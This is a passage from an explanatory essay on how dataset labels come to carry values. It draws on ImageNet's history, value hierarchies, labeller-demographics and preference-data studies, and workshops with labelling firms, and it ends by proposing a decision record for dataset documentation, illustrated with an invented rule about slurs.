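None of the sources is by a labeller, mainly because few such texts exist. Two of the talks date from 2017 and 2019, when Li was looking back on a great success, and such accounts can make decisions seem more inevitable than they were. The 2009 paper and a slide deck from 2010 are better evidence of what people thought at the time. In the 2010 slides, the team asked whether the project was "exploiting chained prisoners" and answered with figures suggesting that most workers had full-time jobs and wanted some extra cash. So the team had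 considered whether it was exploiting workers, but was satisfied with a quick answer.

Denton and colleagues contrast their genealogical method with the "archaeology" of Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* (2019), which uncovered assumptions in the way training datasets label people. Archaeology can show that "Bad Person" is an objectionable category. Genealogy also shows how the category got into the dataset, and therefore which other categories probably got there the same way.

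Tracing a dataset's values also matters when its makers try to repair it. In September 2019, Crawford and Paglen released an app that applied ImageNet's categories for people to users' own faces. Within days, ImageNet's makers announced that they would remove half of the 1.5 million images in those categories, and The Art Newspaper (2019) published Crawford and Paglen's response. The makers later filtered the categories by "safety" and by "imageability", which is roughly whether a word readily brings a picture to mind. The imageability filter corrects the assumption that every noun has a picture. But *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) argues that a fundamental problem remains whenever a dataset sorts people's identities into fixed categories by appearance alone.

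### From a value to a rule

A dataset team can trace its own rules more simply with a values hierarchy, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel introduced in *Translating values into design requirements* (2013). *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes its three levels. A value is a general idea of what is good, a norm is what respecting that value means in a particular setting, and a design requirement is specific enough for someone to carry out.

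The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts one of his examples, housing for hens. The value is animal welfare. One norm is that a hen should have enough living space, and the requirements include at least 450 square centimetres of floor for each hen, which is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. A designer could truthfully trace this requirement to a concern for welfare, even though most people would still feel sorry for a hen kept in that space.

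According to the same article, the hierarchy skips a step, because people have to decide what a value means before they can derive a norm from it. Van de Poel discusses this step at length for privacy. If privacy means secrecy, a health app should collect as little data as possible, but if it means control, the app should let patients decide who sees their data. In the invented dataset, someone who thinks abuse consists of forbidden words will write different guidelines from someone who thinks it depends on intent to hurt.

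Suppose the invented company wants to protect its advertisers. With the extra step included, the hierarchy might look like this:

| Level | In the invented dataset |
|---|---|
| Value | Protecting advertisers |
| Meaning of the value | No advertisement appears next to language that could embarrass the brand |
| Norm | The software should catch every comment that contains a slur |
| Design requirement | Labellers mark every slur as abusive, whoever uses it and however they mean it |

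Every step seems reasonable, but the last one doesn't have to follow. The company could add a separate label for comments that shouldn't appear next to advertisements and leave the definition of abuse unchanged. Van de Poel calls this respecification, or looking for other requirements that satisfy the same value without damaging another. Writing out the levels makes it easier to see where the company had such a choice.

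### From a rule back to a value

A later user of the dataset may have only the guidelines. To work back from these to the values behind them, Van de Poel recommends asking what purpose a requirement was meant to serve. For the rule about slurs, that question has several plausible answers, so the user should work out what else would probably be true if each were correct.

| Possible purpose | What else the user might expect to find |
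|---|---|
| Protecting advertisers | Complaints from advertisers before the rule, and similar rules for swearing |
| Protecting the people insulted | Consultation with them, and equal attention to insults that contain no slur |
| Faster labelling | Complaints about slow or inconsistent work, and simple rules for other hard cases |

If the sales department emailed a request for the rule a week before the manager wrote it, the first answer becomes much more likely. The other answers remain possible, because the manager may also have been glad to simplify the labellers' work. Without such a document, the user can say what the rule does but should present its purpose as a guess.

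The levels also help when people disagree. The Delft Design for Values Institute reports Van de Poel's suggestion that each party draw up its own hierarchy to find out where they differ. A manager and a labeller may both want to protect users and disagree only about whether a slur between friends is an insult. They could perhaps settle that by rewriting one guideline. But if the manager's real aim is to protect advertisers, better wording won't resolve the dispute. The hierarchy also doesn't give the labeller any power to change the rule, and Van de Poel warns that negotiated compromises may reflect the views of the powerful.

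### What the rule does to 1,200 comments

The company can measure the rule's effect exactly if it kept the majority labels from before the rule. Suppose that 1,200 of the 60,000 comments use a slur that the insulted group has reclaimed. Before the rule, 900 of these comments had the majority label "not abusive" and 300 had "abusive". The rule changes the label to "abusive" for all 900 and, for simplicity, changes no other labels.

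| | Comments | Labels reversed | Agreement between first and final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the reclaimed slur | 1,200 | 900 | 25% |
| All others | 58,800 | 0 | 100% |
| Whole dataset | 60,000 | 900 | 98.5% |

An engineer who compares the two versions and sees 98.5 per cent agreement will probably conclude that the rule hardly matters. But it reversed 75 per cent of the labels on the comments it was likely to affect most. The overall figure hides this because those comments are such a small part of the dataset:

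share of dataset changed = group's share of dataset × share changed within the group = 2% × 75% = 1.5%

A rule that affects only these 1,200 labels could not bring overall agreement below 98 per cent, even if it reversed all of them.

Correcting for chance doesn't help much. If the first labels marked 6,000 comments as abusive, Cohen's kappa for the whole dataset would be about 0.92, which most researchers would consider excellent. For the 1,200 comments alone, kappa is exactly zero, which means agreement is no better than chance.

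The pattern of the changes matters as well as their number. All 900 changes made under the rule fall among the 1,200 comments and go in the same direction, so software trained on the final labels would probably learn to flag the group's ordinary conversation. If labellers had instead made 900 random mistakes across the dataset, agreement would also be 98.5 per cent, but only about 18 of the mistakes would fall among those comments.

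The rule might even make the dataset look better. Three labellers will sometimes disagree about what a speaker meant, but almost never about whether the speaker used a word on a list. If the company reports labeller agreement as a measure of quality, the figure will probably rise under the rule, even though the labels no longer record what the speaker meant.

The first labels may still have been wrong. The labellers may not have known how the group uses the word, and someone had to decide which comments counted as reclaimed uses. Members of the group would be better judges, though they might disagree with one another. The calculation measures only what the rule changed, and the team could do it only because it knew which comments to look at. A team without that knowledge would need a statistical study of the labels to find the affected comments.

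### Finding the values one looks for

Unlike the calculation, the interpretive studies may reflect the researchers' own values. Scheuerman and colleagues have backgrounds that include human-computer interaction, gender studies and sociology, and they work on fairness in machine learning. They found that computer vision neglects care, context and positionality, which researchers in their own fields prize. They acknowledge that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently. They consider it a strength of the study that they disclose their position, but disclosure doesn't make them less likely to be wrong.

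Someone with other interests, such as a computer vision researcher, might reasonably have summarised the same material differently and put openness at the top of the list. Ninety-seven of the 114 publications had a website for the dataset, and many makers said they wanted common standards so that others could compare and reproduce results. Where makers published other people's photographs without asking, the researcher might have written "openness over privacy" instead of "efficiency over care".

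As a partial safeguard, two people can code the same documents independently and then measure how often they agree. Scheuerman and colleagues decided against this, on the grounds that the coding required an understanding of how people make vision datasets and that individual answers could be disputed. Instead, they divided up the documents, with the first author coding most of them. They then checked a random five from one another's share and discussed the differences.

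That reason is convincing for a question such as whether a team valued efficiency, but not for whether a publication mentions pay. The counts are probably still sound, because even if the coders had missed four mentions of pay, the total would rise only from 4 to 8 of 63, which would not change the conclusion. They also published their codebook and coded data, so a sceptic could check the counts.

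Coders who agree can both be wrong if they learned to read documents in the same way, just as labellers who share a guide will agree on its mistakes. The main studies have this problem on a larger scale because they share a research programme. Denton, Hanna and Scheuerman co-wrote *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), which set out the programme behind both the count of 114 publications and the genealogy of ImageNet. The studies' findings would be more convincing if researchers who expected a different answer had reached the same one.

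A team can do something similar by asking for a rival reading. Before anyone opens the documents, someone who doubts the main interpretation writes down what they would expect to find if it were false. For the rule about slurs, the doubter might predict that the guidelines treat swearing leniently, and finding this would count against the theory about advertisers. It also helps to search for exceptions, as Scheuerman and colleagues did when they singled out CAFE and the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

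A dataset's makers can correct factual errors, such as a claim that they ignored pay when they had cut a sentence about it to save space. They are less reliable about their own motives, which they may have forgotten or may prefer to describe favorably. Denton and colleagues avoid this problem by treating ImageNet's creators as representatives of a way of thinking and making no claim about their intentions. This is fair to the individuals, but it also means that nothing Li said about her intentions could count against the interpretation.

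Researchers can learn more by studying the work behind a dataset as well as its documents. *Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025), a sociology dissertation from Lund University, examines the work of teaching computers to see. *Decoding Alignment* surveys developers' documentation instead, so it is limited by the same omissions as the studies of vision datasets.

In the invented company, the manager might insist that the rule about slurs was for the users' benefit, although the email from the sales department came first. The team can't tell whether the manager is being evasive or had both aims. It can report the date of the email, the manager's explanation and the 900 reversed labels, and mark its view of the motive as an inference.

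## What do labels, and labellers' own reasons, show about whose values a dataset carries?

Most dataset teams leave nothing as helpful as the invented sales department's email, but they do leave labels. A researcher can compare these with the judgements of people from different backgrounds, or look for values that the labels consistently favour. If the labellers can still be reached, the researcher can also ask them why they chose as they did.

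### Whose judgements do the labels match?

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to relabel 300 examples from each of two datasets. Social Chemistry records how acceptable people find everyday actions, and Dynahate records whether a text is hate speech. The examples were put on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. By May 2023, 1,096 people from 87 countries had given 16,299 labels. They often disagreed. For example, men on average rated "telling a woman what to do" as okay, while women rated it as bad.

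For each group, the researchers averaged the ratings of each example and correlated these averages with the dataset's own labels. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Group | Social Chemistry: ratings given | Correlation | Dynahate: ratings given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 4,025 | 0.70 |
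| Grew up in Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 54 | 0.38 |
| Grew up in Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 65 | 0.39 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.73 | 1,831 | 0.69 |
| Black | 465 | 0.61 | 287 | 0.56 |
| Latino | 314 | 0.62 | 239 | 0.43 |

Both datasets agreed fairly well with the judgements of White, college-educated volunteers from English-speaking countries. These volunteers resemble the original labellers, who in Social Chemistry's case were largely White, female, college-educated and American.

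The sizes of the groups complicate this comparison. Volunteers from English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per Social Chemistry example, while those from Latin America gave fewer than one. An average of 28 opinions is much steadier than a single opinion, and random variation lowers a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the group's average)

Suppose that both groups' real views have a correlation of 0.78 with the dataset's labels, and that a single rating has a reliability of 0.4 (meaning that 40 per cent of the variation in single ratings reflects the group's shared view). The observed correlation would be 0.76 for the average of 28 ratings and 0.49 for a single rating, and the gap between them is close to the real one. The number of ratings can't explain everything, since the Baltic volunteers gave only 140 and their correlation was still 0.73.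 But auditors who want to rank groups should collect the same number of ratings per example from each.

### How much depends on the labeller?

Later research has mostly found that demographic groups explain little of the variation in labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 per cent of the variation in sexism labels to differences between the tweets being labelled, which leaves 8 per cent for demographics and unexplained error together. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much of the variation may come from individuals' reactions to particular items.

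*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about American elections, also reports generally small associations. The largest was between a labeller's political ideology and the label "speculation", with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even that figure is uncertain, because the test treats about 3,000 labelling assignments as separate observations when only 34 workers did them. One busy worker's habits could therefore look like the opinion of a whole political group.

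A small overall share can also hide a large difference between groups. In the study of sexism, the odds that a Black labeller would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White labeller. Gender made no significant difference, so a team that recruited equal numbers of men and women to make its labels fairer might have balanced the wrong characteristic. The 92 per cent also depends on which tweets the researchers used. If a dataset mixes blatant insults with remarks about the weather, differences between tweets will explain nearly all the variation in labels, even if labellers split along group lines on every borderline tweet. An overall figure hid the effect of the invented rule about slurs in the same way.

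### Looking for values in preferences

Much of the data used to train chat models records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the values in such data. They compiled a list of seven values from philosophy and ethics journals, and five researchers used it to sort 6,501 examples from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. In a trial on 200 examples, the researchers agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). They assigned 37 per cent of the 6,501 examples to information seeking, 31 per cent to wisdom and knowledge, and only 3 per cent to justice and rights. Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on these examples and ran it on the whole dataset and two others. When people checked 500 of its classifications, 84 per cent were right.

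They concluded that the datasets under-represent justice, well-being and other social values. But in Anthropic's dataset, the classifier found wisdom and knowledge in 33.84 per cent of the answers that labellers chose and 33.71 per cent of those they rejected. It found justice in 1.76 per cent of both. If the labellers had favoured answers that expressed justice, justice should have been more common among the chosen answers.

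The classification seems to show mainly what people asked about. The researchers filed a question under "wisdom and knowledge" that asked which branch of the American military has the most personnel. They filed an exchange under "civility and tolerance" in which someone asked how to make society less beneficial to women and the chosen answer suggested redefining the word "woman". "Civility" describes the subject of that exchange, not the answer. Topics still matter, because a model can't learn much about justice from data that hardly mention it, but they don't show what the labellers valued.

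*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examines labellers' choices more directly by analysing how the two answers in each pair differ. The researchers' software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one list from the other and breaks the difference into 32 recurring features. About four of these apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for its length.

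They applied this method to seven datasets and found conflicting preferences. On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points. A developer who combined the two datasets would train a model on opposite judgements of much the same behaviour.

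Labellers for two of the seven datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's makers took answers from 21 language models, and these answers differed mostly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's makers told one model to write four answers with diverse values, and these differed in substance. A labeller who wants a more traditional answer can't choose one if all the answers are secular. Whoever generates the answers therefore limits which values labellers can express, and readers couldn't see this from the instructions or the labellers' demographics.

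Even a strong preference can be misleading about what labellers value. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts, so the result doesn't show that the labellers didn't care about the environment. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses preference data into a short list of written principles, which can be misread in the same way. "Prefer answers that don't mention sustainability" would predict these choices well but give the wrong reason for them.

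### Different causes can produce the same labels

None of these comparisons can show who imposed a value on a dataset. Suppose members of the insulted group relabel the 1,200 invented comments containing the reclaimed slur and call nearly all of them harmless, while the finished file marks every one as abusive. The original labellers may have misunderstood the comments, understood them but followed the rule, or split each time, with one in three objecting and losing the vote. The finished file would be the same in each case. The invented team knows the rule was responsible only because the team kept the earlier labels.

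Working conditions can also lead groups to label differently. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on labelling, describes workers in insecure jobs who give the answer they think the requester wants, because an honest one might cost them money. LabintheWild's volunteers were unpaid, so when their judgements differ from a dataset's labels, it may be partly because they were freer to disagree.

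To separate these causes, a team has to vary each one independently. The invented company could recruit 30 labellers from the insulted group and 30 from outside it, then have half of each group apply the rule about slurs and the other half use their own judgement. If the two groups agree under the rule and disagree without it, the rule has overridden a difference of opinion.

### What a majority vote discards

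Suppose 30 of the 120 invented labellers recognise a certain insult, the other 90 take it for an ordinary word, and 1,000 comments contain it. If the outsourcing firm assigns three labellers to each comment at random, about 580 comments will get at least one vote for "abusive", but only about 150 will get a majority. By keeping only the majority label, the company would discard about 430 correct warnings. If it kept the separate votes, with a code number for each labeller, a later user could notice that the same 30 people kept objecting to the same word, a pattern that careless mistakes wouldn't produce.

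In preference data too, the way developers combine conflicting preferences determines which valid interpretations a model can learn from, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping each labeller's answers, and notes that a choice between two options loses a lot of information even before the answers are combined. A labeller who dislikes both options still has to pick one, whereas separate ratings would record the dislike.

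*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) asks dataset teams to justify such decisions in writing. Its questions cover five stages, from wording the task to releasing and maintaining the dataset. A team has to say whether some perspectives should count for more, whether others would be harmful to include, and how it found or excluded people who hold them. The team also reports whether the labellers included people from communities the dataset may affect, what it learned from disagreements among labellers, and how individual answers relate to the final labels.

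In their hypothetical example, a team wants 20,000 tweets labelled for toxicity. It recruits people who have experienced online harassment and tests them on several tweets it considers unmistakably toxic, turning away anyone who fails to label them as toxic. Like the entry test for *D2VBench*, this can exclude people who merely disagree. But the team states the test and the reason for it, so a reader can object. The example shows what a good answer might look like, but not whether writing it down leads to better labels.

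Relevant experience isn't always an advantage, either. Díaz and colleagues cite a study of tweets by young people involved with gangs in Chicago, in which people with ties to the community read the tweets quite differently from trained graduate students in social work. They also cite research in which medical experts were more likely than laypeople to say that a text stated a medical relationship when it didn't, because the experts already knew that the relationship was real.

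### Asking labellers about themselves

Separate votes show that a labeller disagreed, but not why. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had labellers explain how their social position affected each judgement, a practice they call reflexive annotating. They recruited 30 people aged 19 to 67 through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants first stated their ethnicity, gender and ability, then noted how these had helped or hindered them in areas such as work and education.

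In the main task, participants rated the fairness of two short texts. One was a job advert for an assistant to senior managers that required native English and encouraged women to apply because of their multitasking skills. The other advertised luxury skincare. After rating a text, participants highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with one or more parts of their identity, and explained the connection. They could choose from 11 categories, such as class and religion, or add their own.

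One Black woman connected the vacancy with her gender and the skincare advertisement with her ethnicity. A demographic form would have recorded her gender and ethnicity for both texts, and an analyst would have had to guess which one mattered for each. A non-binary participant added two tags that weren't on the list, for feminist commitments and for sex assigned at birth. Other participants imagined experiences they hadn't had. One man said he had never faced discrimination when applying for a job but could easily imagine how it would upset someone.

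The explanations also showed opposite reactions to the same words. A promise of "flawless fairness" pleased a Black woman who was unhappy with her skin, while a White woman took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough. Another participant's first rating of the vacancy as very fair didn't reflect her considered opinion, because she then realised that requiring native English would exclude bilingual people who are perfectly fluent.

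The tags were less informative than the explanations. The woman who had reconsidered the vacancy wrote that people on low incomes might feel excluded by luxury products, but she tagged the passage as being about gender. Arzberger and colleagues treat this as a mismatch, though she had also mentioned beauty ideals for women. An analyst who counted only the tags would have missed her point about income.

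The researchers invited all 30 participants to an hour-long interview, and five accepted. One had highlighted the line encouraging women to apply but hadn't said whether she approved, because she thought it was obvious that she did. Another felt guilty about admitting the advantages of being White, and a third found some childhood memories painful. A few participants had given very short answers in the written task, such as the single word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret this as a decision not to put in more effort, but some may just have been in a hurry.

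The study had no comparison group, and its texts were full of deliberate cues about gender and class. Participants had also described their ethnicity, gender and ability before rating anything, so they may have brought up their identity because the researchers had just asked about it.

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, October 2026) reported an experiment with a comparison group. Each of 104 people rated the harmfulness of ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender and explained every rating. Beforehand, 60 of them read a short account of a public dispute, talked to a chatbot about their own experience, and received a first-person summary of what they had said. The other 44 went straight to the posts.

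| | With the conversation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Spread of ratings, in bits (at most 2.32) | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Explanations based on the person's own position | 50.8% | 20.8% |
| Explanations based only on the literal wording | 12.5% | 40.8% |
| Median length of the session | 51.4 minutes | 43.8 minutes |

The figures for explanations come from a subsample of 24 people. The change was largest among those the researchers had not recruited for relevant experience. Some of them drew on their class or the region where they grew up to judge posts about gender, and a recruiter who asked only about gender would not have learned this.

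The conversation may have reminded labellers of things they knew, or they may have inferred from it what the researchers hoped to hear. The wider spread of ratings suggests that it didn't simply push everyone towards the same harsher rating. Either way, asking about experience changed the labels, so a team that wants to know why its existing labels came out as they did should ask after the labelling.

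People may find it easier to name a value once something has violated it. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers kept diaries of unsuitable responses from language models and then discussed which values were at risk, such as research integrity. The study concerns people who use models, but a dataset team could similarly ask each labeller to point to a comment that the guidelines made them label wrongly.

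### When do instructions matter more?

Fieldwork at outsourcing firms suggests that instructions matter more than labellers' own views, while the experiments show that labellers' views also affect the labels. Both can be right, because tasks vary in how much they leave to the labeller's judgement. *Activating the Annotator* uses a distinction drawn by Paul Röttger and others between prescriptive tasks, in which labellers apply someone else's definition, and descriptive tasks, in which they give their own opinion. A platform that wants to enforce its published policy has good reason to choose a prescriptive task, and Díaz and colleagues accept that such a task may need to exclude labellers' experience.

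| Task | What probably has the most influence |
|---|---|
| Sorting faces into a client's seven ethnicities | The client's list |
| Marking every comment that contains a listed slur | The rule |
| Deciding whether a comment is abusive, with no definition | The labeller |
| Choosing the better of two answers about abortion | The labeller, within the limits of the two answers |

The third row assumes that labellers feel free to answer honestly. If they expect to lose pay for an unusual answer, they may guess the requester's opinion when asked for their own.

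### The costs to labellers

Reflexive annotating is slow. Participants in *Label from Somewhere*, who were paid £9 an hour, spent an average of 32 minutes on two texts. At 16 minutes per label, explaining all 180,000 labels in the invented dataset would take 48,000 hours. Much of the participants' time went on introductory exercises that nobody would need to repeat, but even five minutes per label would add up to 15,000 hours. Asking the three labellers of each of 200 disputed comments to explain their votes would be more realistic, taking about 160 hours at 16 minutes per label.

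The company should pay for that time. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which crowdworkers did 18 minutes of unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every paid hour. An optional comment box could easily add to that unpaid work. Labellers should also be able to decline without losing work, since some questions concern illness, discrimination and other painful matters.

A labeller's explanation can identify them more easily than a table of ages and native languages, since one sentence about a childhood in a particular town may be enough. As with the names behind a power map, someone outside the outsourcing firm should keep the originals, and the team could publish only a summary.

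A different risk with statistical comparisons is that readers will take a group's average for the opinion of everyone in it. Santy and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a few participants may end up representing an entire community. It would help to publish the range of answers within each group and to let labellers say which parts of their background mattered, though a fixed list of tags can bring stereotypes back.

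### Reasons invented afterwards

Labellers may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with their choice, or may not have had a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form a preference only when asked for one. When they removed the least consistent labellers from their data, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Keeping each labeller's vote separate doesn't solve this problem, because the votes don't show which opinions are settled. A team can show labellers some of the same items again a few weeks later and report how often their answers change.

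Movva and colleagues offer some evidence for labellers' explanations. Community Alignment's labellers wrote reasons for their choices, and 60.4 per cent of these reasons matched at least one feature on which the two answers differed, compared with 33.3 per cent for features picked at random. So the labellers were describing the answers in front of them. But people who made up a reason afterwards would also look for a difference between the answers, and their reasons would match just as well.

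A better test is to change the reason the labeller gives. If she says she marked an invented comment as abusive because of a slur, the team can later show her the same comment with a neutral word in place of the slur. If she still marks it as abusive, the slur can't have been her only reason.

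## What should the record say, and who should write it?

Labellers' explanations are of little use to others unless someone writes them down where they can be found. Miceli and colleagues' *Documenting Data Production Processes* is the main attempt to design a suitable record with labellers. Over two and a half years, the researchers worked with the outsourcing firms Action Data in Sofia and Alamo (almost certainly Emérita) in Buenos Aires. They did 33 interviews, 19 in person in 2019 and the rest remotely in 2020 and 2021. In autumn 2021 they held five online workshops, two with Alamo and three with Action Data, and paid each participant €15 an hour.

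### What the managers wrote

When the researchers arrived in 2019, Alamo mainly documented its workers' mistakes. The quality assurance department turned the figures into a scoreboard visible to the whole company. Action Data had no standard documents. The researchers advised both firms to tell workers more about the projects, and managers at both then developed prototypes.

| Document | Firm | Contents | Main purpose |
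|---|---|---|---|
| Project wiki | Alamo | Processes, tools and best practices for each project | Training workers and preserving what teams had learned |
| Scope-of-work form | Action Data | Tasks, payment, deadlines and each organisation's responsibilities | Settling the terms before work starts |
| Dataset form | Action Data | Information about the dataset, added during and after the project | Giving the client something to publish |
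| Post-mortem | Action Data | Problems that came up during the project | Learning from them afterwards |

Eva, Action Data's founder, wanted the scope-of-work form to stop clients from adding requirements after they had agreed to the work. The form protected her firm more than it protected the labellers. Managers filled it out in English, which most of the Syrian labellers couldn't read.

Nati, who by then led the redesign of Alamo's documentation, had asked her colleagues what they wanted it to contain. But clients began to read the wiki and ask for additions, and the teams increasingly wrote with clients in mind. Sole, who led a labelling team, wondered, "who am I doing this for?" Some labellers at the workshops hadn't realised that they could read other projects' pages. Others asked for access to the complete versions, and managers answered that clients often wanted access restricted.

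### Clients play the labellers

Action Data's second workshop included three researchers from the Nordic university that had ordered the labelled harbour videos. The participants split into groups and played one another's roles. The university researchers played the labellers and wrote down what a labeller would need to know: the types of label, difficult cases, the desired output and how precise the labels had to be.

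The real labellers then added what the job would pay and what ethical problems the data raised. By ethical problems they meant both possible harm to the people in the data and the effect that violent or disturbing material might have on whoever labelled it. Their card about pay lists three parties who might know the answer: the client, Action Data, and Ranua (the Syrian organisation that had recruited them). A labeller asking about pay could easily be sent from one to the next.

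Precision also turned out to be partly a question of pay. Clients treat it as a technical specification, but labellers who earn a fixed amount per project make less per hour if every outline takes longer. Clients and managers usually decide how precise the outlines must be without the labellers.

Three academics with ten minutes for the exercise aren't a fair sample of clients, and with more time one of them might have thought of pay. But labellers were in the meeting to correct them. A company that drafts its record alone has no labellers there to correct it.

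### Ten questions from the workers

From the workshops, Miceli and colleagues derived five considerations for designing documentation and illustrated each with two questions that workers wanted answered.

| Documentation should be | Workers' questions |
|---|---|
| Collaborative | Who is the client? Who else is working on the project? |
| A means of communication | What kind of data are these, and where do they come from? What have we learned from the project? |
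| Continuous, not a one-time task | How has the project changed? What will the data be used for? |
| Part of the normal workflow | What should we do with the data? Which tools do we use? |
| Adaptable to different people's needs | How hard is the task? What does it pay each worker? |

Workers asked some of these questions for practical reasons that an outsider might miss. Action Data's labellers wanted to know who else was on a project because they shared its payment. They wanted to know where the data came from partly so they could be warned about violent material. They also suggested asking clients for a written commitment not to use personal data for harmful purposes. Alamo's workers, who had fixed salaries and regular performance reviews, were more interested in the client's quality standards.

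Published papers answer some of these questions, but often incompletely. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract what 1,603 papers on language technology reported about 2,667 labelling tasks. Of the task descriptions from 2022 to 2025, 36.7 per cent didn't mention pay and 31.8 per cent gave an exact rate. No method for resolving disagreements was given in 75.6 per cent, though this includes tasks with only one labeller, which had no disagreements to resolve. Even an exact rate in a paper comes too late for the labeller, who needs it before starting work.

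None of the ten questions is about who chose the categories or had the right to change them, although the workers did want to help write instructions and have their feedback reach clients. If a record answered only their questions, labellers would understand the job much better, but later users would learn hardly anything about who made the decisions.

### Who was missing from the workshops

Alamo repeatedly declined to bring a client. It also turned down a session for labellers alone, citing scheduling problems, so its 13 labellers discussed documentation with four managers present. Action Data agreed to both. When its Syrian labellers met without managers, their main concern was earning a living wage.

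Miceli and colleagues attribute the two groups' different priorities to how the firms paid them. This is plausible, but Alamo's labellers could not discuss pay at the workshops without their managers hearing. They might have raised it in private.

The researchers also had to negotiate with Alamo over which workers could attend and how many. They had to keep their criticism mild enough not to lose access to the firms. They don't report any project that used a record built on the workers' questions. The study is good evidence of what these workers wanted to know when they could ask, but it can't show how much the answers would have helped them.

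Workers can also start such research themselves. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes a seven-month project that ACMU, a union of content moderators, planned as an equal partner with the organisation PersonalData.IO. The two agreed how to divide the budget, and participants mapped data-work companies from their own knowledge and experience. The union distributed a questionnaire through its own network, so no manager chose who received it. The network probably missed workers who avoid unions, but selection by Alamo's managers would be unlikely to fix that.

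### One record for several readers

Miceli and colleagues describe documentation as a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that several groups use in different ways but still recognise as the same thing. In one of their examples, a botanist and an official use maps of the same city, the botanist to find gardens and the official to find political boundaries. Similarly, a labeller might check a dataset record for the pay, a client for proof that the firm followed instructions, and a later user for the meaning of a label.

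The idea is a useful warning against writing for a single reader, as Alamo's teams came to do, but it doesn't specify which information everyone needs.

Groups can share a boundary object without agreeing. Miceli and colleagues would therefore record conflicting views, because seeking consensus may favour the groups that are already dominant. The company could record a labeller's objection to the invented rule about slurs and still enforce the rule. Courts similarly publish dissenting opinions alongside binding judgments.

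### Nine fields

Software engineers already have a format that suits this purpose. In Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), Michael Nygard proposed writing a short file for each important decision about how a program is built, with its context, status and consequences. He argued that newcomers who can't find the reason for a decision can only accept or change it blindly. He also thought that nobody reads long documents or keeps them up to date. The guide *Architecture Decision Record* (2026) also recommends listing the serious alternatives, and suggests that short decision records could be useful outside software.

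A dataset team needs some fields that engineers usually don't need, because the people affected by a decision often had no part in making it. The nine fields below combine the engineers' format with the workers' questions and the methods for mapping power and tracing values.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Decision | The rule or choice, in words a labeller could follow |
| Decider | The job title of whoever made the final choice |
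| Authority | What gave them the right to decide, such as a contract or a vote |
| Reason | The reason they gave, followed by any other evidence of their motive |
| Alternatives rejected | The options they considered and why they turned them down |
| Objections | Who disagreed (by role), what they said and what happened next |
| Who was absent | People with a stake in the decision who had no say, and why |
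| Who may read the entry | Which groups can see it, and who keeps anything left out |
| Date | When the decision took effect and when someone wrote the entry |

Nygard wants engineers to describe the context in neutral language. That is reasonable for a choice between two databases, but a manager and a labeller may disagree on how to describe a slur neutrally. It's safer to attribute each claim to whoever made it.

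It also helps to include evidence for what the record says. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for auditing dataset documentation, distinguishes a plain "yes" from a "yes" with evidence or justification. A team gets a plain "yes" for writing that people consented voluntarily, and a "yes" with evidence if it also shows the message those people received. For the invented rule about slurs, the sales department's email would be evidence for or against the stated reason.

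The field for absent people should include the reason for their absence, so that a later user can tell whether they refused, couldn't take part, or never received an invitation. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved outside participants, some of which explained whom they had left out. For example, one project to build a tool for healthcare workers didn't recruit patients, who were harder to involve and less directly connected with the tool. A researcher interviewed for the paper regretted leaving out one group, but including them would have meant getting past the ethics board and other obstacles, which could have added years to the study. Other researchers had written to organisations and received no reply, which one interviewee thought could be a sign of distrust.

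A team could limit entries to decisions that change the labels for a recognisable group of people, that someone objects to, or that nobody will be able to undo. For the invented dataset, these would probably include the choice of comments, the two categories, the definition of abuse, the majority rule, the rule about slurs and any decision to delete the individual votes.

### Two descriptions of the slur rule

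A careful team might describe the labelling of the invented comments in a datasheet like this:

> Three labellers marked each comment as abusive or not abusive. Under the guidelines, every comment that contains a listed slur is abusive. We kept the majority label.

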